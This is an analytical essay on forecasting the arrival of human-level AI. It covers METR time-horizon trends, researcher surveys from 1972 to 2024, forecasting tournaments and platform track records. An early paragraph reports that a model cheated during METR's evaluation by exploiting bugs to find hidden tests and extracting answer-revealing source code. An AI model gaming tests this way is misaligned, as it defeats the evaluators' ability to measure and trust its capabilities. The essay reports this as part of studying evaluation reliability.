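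Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs to find hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

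Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newer evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that METR's updated suite includes much longer tasks. He relays an account in The Information that gives a horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

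### From a trend to a year

Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. A working month of 167 hours is then log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is about 7. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as in METR's data, it starts at 3.2 hours, and reaching either length takes 2.3 more doublings.

| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
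|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 50% | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One month of work | 80% | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One year of work | 50% | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One year of work | 80% | April 2029 | August 2031 |

For month-long tasks at 50% success, switching from the fast trend to the slow one delays the date by ten months. On the fast trend, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by nine months, and requiring year-long tasks instead of month-long ones delays it by 14. A forecaster who knew the trend exactly would still have to decide what task length and reliability count as human level, which METR's data don't determine.

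Most employers want more than 80% reliability. If METR's curve held at the extremes, the horizon at 99% success would be about 200 times shorter than at 50%, so a 16-hour horizon would shrink to under five minutes. Making up that difference would take almost eight more doublings, or two and a half years on the fast trend. These figures are only illustrative, because METR says it would need many more tasks to measure 99% success properly.

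The fast trend has done well so far. It implies a horizon of about 45 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while the slow trend implies 29. The reported horizon of a 40-hour working week is closer to the fast trend, but the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed and the old ones had a limit of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September, it reaches month-long tasks in April 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

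### When AI speeds up the trend

A straight extrapolation assumes that AI systems won't change the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Project tries to model that change. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would take, and so when it would arrive.

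The forecasters therefore also have to choose a threshold. Alexander reports their guess that AI would seriously begin to improve itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though they warn that this may not match METR's scale. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were still four years apart, though they had worked on the same model. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander leans towards Lifland, partly because Kokotajlo's view depends on a long argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the improvement of algorithms.

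There is now some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, less than a year away.

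That is a large inference from an estimate that relies on scores from a capabilities index, covers one company and has a wide range. METR reported finding no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the published version omits the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. The finding is a good reason to give early dates more weight, but it isn't enough to establish a specific date.

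### Are the tasks like real work?

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily job. Its tasks are mostly about software, come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Models do worse on messier tasks. METR also bases its task times on people who are new to each project, as a recent hire would be. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own coding tasks as the staff who maintained the code.

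Ramez Naam thinks these differences make the extrapolations badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the gap between the two is growing. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives some of OpenAI's figures. Between March and the autumn, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight.

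These figures are far below METR's. Fitting METR's curve to the four percentages, with the two groups treated as three-hour and six-hour tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in the autumn. A 40-hour working week is 17 times the autumn figure. That ratio is within the range found between contractors and maintainers, so much of the difference may come from whose time is used to measure task length. If the gap stayed at 17-fold, a given horizon would arrive about 15 months later at the most recent doubling time.

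The gap may not be constant. On the same rough fit, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled in about five months, a pace that would reach month-long tasks in 2029. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17, and at that pace month-long tasks wouldn't arrive until about 2041. Four percentages are too few to support a forecast that far ahead, and OpenAI warns that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. But Naam also finds slow growth at 80% success, so reliable performance on real work may not improve as fast as performance on METR's benchmark.

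Success also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training, but only 25% when writing code to run and serve models. Staff said people still came up with most of the main ideas. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 research staff would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. An AI can therefore be extremely valuable while failing at much of the job, and forecasting human-level AI requires predicting when those failures will end.

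### What could break the trends

Developers can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the recent rate forever, and Alexander expects a worldwide shortage around 2028. Cotra allowed for a slowdown in her 2022 forecast. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2040 but only a 10% chance in the following decade, because spending on training would by then be too high to keep growing quickly.

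By Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because computation grows 3.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would take about 2.2 times as long to double. If this happened at the start of 2028, and a four-month doubling time for the horizon lengthened in proportion, AI would reach 80% success on year-long tasks in October 2030 instead of April 2029. The date for 50% success on month-long tasks would not change, because it falls before 2028. The delay would be longer if researchers need more computation to find better algorithms, as Alexander suspects they might.

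A more basic objection is that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. For example, they might never learn continuously from experience as people do, and notes stored outside the model might be a poor substitute. Training could also become harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. The usual reply is that neural networks have kept improving since 2020, when the same doubts would have applied, and Cotra counted the fact that progress hadn't stalled as modest evidence for her model. But the improvement could still stop, and a model could complete longer and longer software tasks without acquiring an ability that METR's tasks don't require.

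A forecaster who takes seriously the possibility that existing methods will fall short should leave room for much later dates. In 2020 Cotra gave an 80% chance that existing methods would produce transformative AI with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, leaving a 20% chance that they would not. Alexander, who defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He can use METR's trend to defend the earlier dates, but the 25% he reserves for after 2045 mostly reflects how likely he thinks the rest of his reasoning is to be wrong.

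## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2024

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to decide what level of computing power or task length counts as human level. A survey leaves that decision to people who build AI systems and know which problems are hard. It can also reach people who never make public predictions, including those who think human-level AI is a century away.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

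The earliest known survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach human level. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Donald Michie, the head of AI research at Edinburgh, published the results. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he gave few details of the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

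In the 1972 survey, almost nobody chose five or ten years, and 42% chose more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, published before the 50 years were up, pointed out that nearly three quarters of the answers had not yet turned out wrong. About 30% must therefore have chosen 50 years, and a little over a quarter 20 years or less. That makes the median answer 50 years, or 2022.

These researchers were much more cautious than Simon, Minsky or Good. The scientists who told Lighthill in the same year that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s evidently held a minority view. AI Impacts reports that the median predicted wait in 1972 was longer than in almost all later surveys. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole poll as one prediction in their collection, which gave its 67 respondents the same weight as a single journalist.

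Even so, more than half of the 67 were too optimistic, because 2022 passed without human-level AI. The poll also doesn't show how pessimistic the other 42% were, since "more than 50 years" could mean 60 years or 600.

### Who gets asked

The next surveys came about three decades later, and many reached mainly enthusiasts. AI Impacts found that one surveyor had asked the acquaintances of someone keen on AGI, and that about half of the people Alexander Kruel interviewed worked on AGI. In a review, Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, complains that the participants in most of these surveys either weren't AI scientists or were mainly people already committed to the idea of human-level AI.

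The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best known of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. They polled four groups, including people who had attended a conference Müller organised, and got a median date between 2040 and 2050. Recruiting at conferences about AGI probably skews the sample toward earlier dates, because people who think AGI is 200 years away are unlikely to attend.

In 2016, AI Impacts improved on earlier surveys by inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they had any interest in human-level AI. It repeated the survey in 2022, with about 700 respondents from two venues, and in 2023, with 2,778 from six. For the fourth round, in December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited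 by mistake. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

A response rate of 10% leaves plenty of room for bias. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page, so few people gave up halfway. The bigger worry is about those who never started. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they could compare. That is reassuring, but optimists and pessimists can't be compared this way, because nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation believe.

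AI Impacts also thinks the 2024 round probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. These researchers see unreleased models but may gain from early forecasts, so having too few of them could make the survey less informed, less biased, or both.

### Four rounds and two targets

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
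|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Accounts of the 2022 round differ by a year. The 2138 date comes from the 122-year average in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many respondents probably changed their minds after using them.

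The 2042 date was already 21 months old when AI Impacts published it. It reflects researchers' views in December 2024, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was well under two hours.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later, although the HLMI date moved slightly earlier. A plausible explanation is that respondents have no firm opinion about whether something will take 100 years or 150, so small differences in their answers move the combined date by decades. This is more plausible than respondents simply expecting a few occupations to be automated later than the rest, because good news about AI should then have moved both dates earlier. The judgement calls in curve-fitting that Adamczewski describes also matter more when most of the curve lies beyond the years that respondents named.

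The gap between the two targets narrowed from about 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain it. The definition of HLMI, which Mowshowitz calls "a very high bar" in *AI Impacts Survey*, covers all tasks, including physical ones, so physical work can't account for the gap unless respondents misread the question.

Averaging also hides how much researchers disagree. In 2016, those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, a difference almost as large as the 45-year wait in the combined forecast. Both groups had published at the same conferences and presumably knew similar technical facts. At least one group must have been far off, but the survey doesn't show which.

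### Asking for years or for probabilities

In every round, AI Impacts has asked some respondents for a year and others for a probability. Asking for a probability usually produces later dates, and in 2023 it doubled the predicted wait for HLMI.

The wording of the question had an equally large effect in 2016. People asked to name a year gave an even chance of HLMI within 40 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. If the yearly chance is constant, 30% within 40 years means that an even chance takes about 78 years, roughly twice as long.

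The effect varies by task. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, compared the two wordings for ten narrower tasks in the survey. Asking for a probability gave later dates for five tasks, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. Respondents who named a year gave a 50% chance that AI would write a top-forty song within ten years, while those who gave a probability put it at 27.5%.

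Nobody knows why this happens. Perhaps people asked for a year start from the present and stop at the first date that sounds reasonable, while people asked for a probability start from "probably not" and adjust too little. Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have had a settled forecast before they read the question. AI Impacts weights both wordings equally, which is a sensible compromise, but it makes the published date depend partly on the surveyors' choice. If they had used only one wording in 2023, the median would have been several years earlier or later than 2047.

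### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry. Respondents gave the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore checked the results in February 2023, six and a half years later. He used the respondents' forecasts for the first five and a half years, allowing one more year for a laboratory to build the system and announce it. He judged that AI could do ten of the 32 tasks. The respondents' probabilities added up to about nine, so they had judged the overall pace well.

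To calculate a Brier score, Levermore gave each task the highest of its three probabilities whose year had arrived, with a minimum of 10%. A task with a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten therefore counted as 10% if year ten had not arrived. He then repeated the calculation with all the dates moved later or earlier.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 |
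| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| The experts' actual answers | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The experts' dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore gives both 0.26 and 0.27 for the first row. He concludes that the experts were "in general pretty accurate" and that people should therefore trust their unresolved forecasts slightly more.

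That seems a little generous. Giving every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. That percentage relies on knowing that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, which nobody knew in 2016, but spreading the experts' own expected total of about nine evenly, at 29% per task, would have scored 0.22. The experts' opinions about *which* tasks would come first therefore barely improved their score. They did much better than the shuffled dates, but those are easy to beat because shuffling moves confident forecasts onto the wrong tasks.

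The penalties for shifting the dates may also be smaller than Levermore reports. If we apply the rule he describes to the rounded dates he published, the experts' actual answers still score 0.21, but multiplying their waits by 1.5 gives 0.24 and dividing them by 1.5 gives 0.25. The experts' own dates still score best, but the margin is small for a sample of 32.

The experts underestimated AI's progress in language and coding and overestimated it in robotics and game-playing. Of the 24 tasks that Levermore counted at 10%, AI had achieved six, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Of the seven he counted at 50%, it had achieved three. The other four were folding laundry and three challenges involving computer games.

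Levermore calls his judgements "somewhat subjective" and thinks the true number of successes could be from seven to 15. For example, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he counted getting high marks for a high-school essay as not yet achieved, and another judge might well have disagreed.

The forecasts for 2026 make a better test, because the experts gave 15 of the 32 tasks an even chance of being feasible within ten years. If those forecasts were well calibrated, AI should have managed seven or eight of the 15 by the middle of 2026. Levermore counted six that it had already managed by February 2023. AI has improved so much since then that the final number is probably well above eight, which would mean the ten-year dates were too late. Confirming this would require a proper rescoring, because most of the remaining tasks have detailed criteria and several involve robots or games.

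### An unsolved problem in mathematics

Researchers also gave dates for much harder tasks. In 2016 they estimated an even chance that AI would generate and prove top-level theorems within 50 years. By 2023 their estimate for proving theorems good enough for a leading journal had fallen to 22 years, and VentureBeat reports an estimate of 27 years for solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Mathematicians have solved one of the seven famous problems on that list, which the Clay Mathematics Institute drew up in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each.

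The December 2024 survey repeated the question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median date of about 2054. That was roughly four years later than the 2023 answer, even though respondents' date for HLMI had moved five years earlier, and it was 12 years after their HLMI date. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since machines that were better than every mathematician might still fail to solve a problem that has defeated every mathematician. But a 12-year delay would be strange, and it seems more likely that respondents considered each question separately and never compared their answers.

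In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. According to Todd, nobody had formally validated the result by late October, and validation could take several years. The delay is partly due to the Clay Institute's rules, which require a two-year wait after publication before it considers awarding the prize.

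The forecast could be wrong even if the proof contains a mistake. The survey question was about an unsolved problem *like* a Millennium problem, and OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. If some of those are important enough and their proofs are correct, AI solved such a problem 28 years before the median date.

If the yearly chance were constant, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. In a survey with 30 questions of this kind, we should expect about one such surprise. People also notice the most dramatic miss and forget the ordinary forecasts around it. So this result should lower our confidence in the researchers' dates, but by less than the 28-year gap suggests.

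Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also missed it, though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected original insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, which was reasonable at the time. An optimist made nearly the same mistake as the average researcher, so the cause was probably a shared view of how mathematics works, and asking more researchers wouldn't have corrected it.

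### Have the dates drifted?

The median forecast for human-level AI was 50 years away in a 1972 survey and 45 years away in a 2016 survey. The two surveys used different definitions and asked different kinds of people, but taken at face value, the predicted date receded almost as fast as time passed, moving from 2022 to 2061 in the 44 years between them.

The pattern has not held since then. If researchers had kept predicting a wait of 45 years, their median forecast in 2024 would have been 2069, but it was 2042. They weren't following Laplace's rule either, since their predicted wait would then have grown each year, and it shrank from 50 years to 18. Researchers were evidently responding to what they saw AI do, and gave little weight to how long the search had lasted.

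To apply the test for predictable drift to these changes, we need a probability for the same date from each survey round. We can estimate these probabilities roughly from AI Impacts' medians if we assume that each group of respondents thought the yearly chance of HLMI was constant.

| Round | Implied chance of HLMI by 2047 |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% |
| 2022 | 37% |
| 2023 | 50% |
| December 2024 | 59% |

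The probability stayed level for six years and then rose twice. Someone who noticed the big rise in 2023 and bet on another would have won, but this is weak evidence of drift, since two changes will go in the same direction about half the time by chance. The changes also aren't especially large. Their squares add up to about 0.025, while a rational forecaster who starts at 38% should expect a total of about 0.24 (0.38 × 0.62) by the time the question is settled.

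The test is also flawed because each round questioned a different set of people, and no calculation can fix this. A change in the median might mean that researchers changed their minds, or that different researchers replied. Averages can also hide changes in individual forecasts, because one person's move to an earlier date cancels out another's move to a later one.

*Forecasting AI Progress* avoids part of this problem because it resurveyed, in 2019, some of the people who had answered in 2016. The group's median date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though researchers now expected several nearer milestones sooner. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. Still, these are the only people who were surveyed twice, and their answers don't show a steady fall in experts' dates.

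### Experts in AI but not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A researcher who has spent five years improving image recognition knows why current systems make certain mistakes. That knowledge helps them predict what the next model might do, but it helps much less in predicting how much companies will spend on computing in the 2030s or whether someone will find a better method.

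With 2,778 respondents, AI Impacts can measure the average opinion of published researchers quite precisely, apart from any bias in who replies. But a large sample can't correct for something that all the researchers overlook, as seems to have happened with mathematics. A change of wording also moved the 2023 survey's date by 17 years, so it would be a mistake to treat 2047 as accurate to within a few years.

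Surveys are better evidence of how much researchers disagree than of when human-level AI will arrive. A lawmaker can use them to check claims that "the experts" expect it in five years or think it is centuries away, neither of which is true. The 2023 forecast gave some probability to HLMI by 2027 and some to HLMI after 2047, which is a good reason to plan for both cases, even for someone who doubts that researchers have special insight into the date.

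The disagreement has continued since 2024. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks the system wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

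This poll is small, and its definition is easier to meet than HLMI, so it doesn't show that researchers have brought their dates forward by more than a decade since 2024. Some respondents also gave an odd combination of answers. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have said both. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but nobody knows how to predict one, and a multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether they had a reason to expect it.

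Survey organizers could better judge whose dates deserve more weight if they asked the same people every year and included questions whose answers will be known in a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already works roughly this way.

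## Forecasting tournaments and platforms scored against results

Levermore could score the 2016 survey of AI researchers only because it included some narrow tasks with near dates. Forecasting tournaments and platforms include many more questions of that kind and fix the criteria for judging them in advance. Several have scored their AI forecasts, so we can see who was accurate over a few months or years and ask whether that accuracy helps in forecasting a date 20 years away.

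### The persuasion tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They worked through four stages of discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

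By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
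| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the olympiad's gold standard in July 2025. A year later several systems got a perfect score, as *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports.

Both groups did badly here, but the superforecasters did worse. Unexpectedly fast improvement in language models probably explains all four results. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, which would favour the experts by 65 to 1.

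Even the experts' advantage on AI may not come from better judgement. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 for the superforecasters, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

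Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

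The questions suited simple rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on AI benchmarks, where even people who expected improvement underestimated it. The good performance of trend extrapolation is more relevant to AI timelines, and suggests that a forecaster needs a strong reason to depart from a measured trend.

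### One year ahead

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

AI Digest had recruited the respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and they weren't typical AI researchers. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys expected it.

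| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
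| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark medians were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench median was far off. The FrontierMath result was partly luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out.

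Forecasters did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half. This was partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. People who expected AI to transform the world within a decade or so underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also expected the public to be three times as worried about technology as it turned out to be.

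Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI judged that all three ratings had gone up. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each.

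Some respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of the ranges contained it, varying from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That looks like good calibration, but a different result on one or two questions could have changed the figure considerably, because everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes.

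Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about the AI research benchmarks than those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ mainly in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. However, few respondents were as sceptical as Erdil, so the survey mostly compared people with short timelines to people with fairly short ones.

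### The expert panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. A sample of the public answers the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Their median date if it does is 2050, which amounts to only about a 40% chance by that year. On the same assumption, they gave it a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, or about 20% and 60% without the assumption. Their unconditional even-chance date is therefore around 2057. Interpolating between these points gives about a one-in-three chance of AGI within 20 years, compared with 22% from Laplace's rule. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median of 2047.

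The panel's record on nearer questions is poor so far. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The experts' median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel had expected.

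This miss is a little less dramatic than it looks, because there were only 15 problems. According to a reader who commented on the post, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, though not all the same one. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and luck tends to inflate a record because it is the highest score among many models. Todd, a member of the panel, gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems.

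The forecasts for FrontierMath failed more clearly. Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, and was more bullish than most of the panel. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. An early version of Mythos had nearly reached the panel's end-of-year forecast for METR's 80% time horizon before the panel had finished answering.

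Forecasters did better on slower-moving questions. By Todd's account, most of them expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. They expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

The panel's members have raised their expectations since it began. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in 2022, also expected METR's 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

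### Questions about what colleagues will say

Critics objected to one of the panel's first questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. On average, the experts thought 23% would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording.

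An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of colleagues to exaggerate it, would also have answered 23%.

The slow scenario also described fairly fast progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no slower option to choose. A researcher at the institute replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that the panel's other questions capture more extreme possibilities. This is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it does little to justify quoting the answers as probabilities.

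The AGI question avoids this problem by asking how likely a majority of the panel is to agree. But if panelists raise their standards as AI improves, the panel's date could move later even if the technology advances at the same pace.

### Surprises in the same direction

Superforecasters and experts underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, and the panel did so again in 2025 and 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

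Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think this needs a special explanation. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a long list of misses may be one mistake counted many times, and forecasters might just as easily overestimate AI in the coming years.

That would explain the four results in the persuasion tournament, but it is a weaker explanation for forecasts made over several years. By late 2025, panel members could see that earlier forecasts had been too low. If they had fully allowed for this, their next forecasts should have been about as likely to be too high as too low.

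The other explanation is that the superforecasters' usual method is poorly suited to AI. They start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly for the present case. This works for elections and wars, where most years resemble earlier ones, but it will keep producing forecasts that are too low when growth is exponential. Todd blames two mistakes of this kind for his own early misses. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a benchmark score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may soon double from 10% to 20%.

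Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified result, and their median forecasts for the other benchmarks were mostly close. They were unusually optimistic about AI, which made their forecasts more accurate in a year of fast progress but would have made them less accurate in a slow one. People are also more likely to write about forecasts that AI has overtaken than about those that turned out roughly right. The evidence shows that well-regarded forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities since 2022, but it isn't enough to work out how far to adjust their date for AGI.

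### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, thousands of people give probabilities and can update them until a question closes. The site combines their forecasts into a Community Prediction and a separate Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records and pushes the result further from 50%.

Metaculus analysed its own record on AI, partly to answer a claim that its forecasts were "near chance". It had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or date.

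For questions with a numerical answer it used a score called the CRPS. Suppose a forecast gives a probability *F*(*x*) that the answer will be at most *x*, and the true answer turns out to be *o*. With the allowed range rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

CRPS = ∫(*F*(*x*) − 1{*o* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

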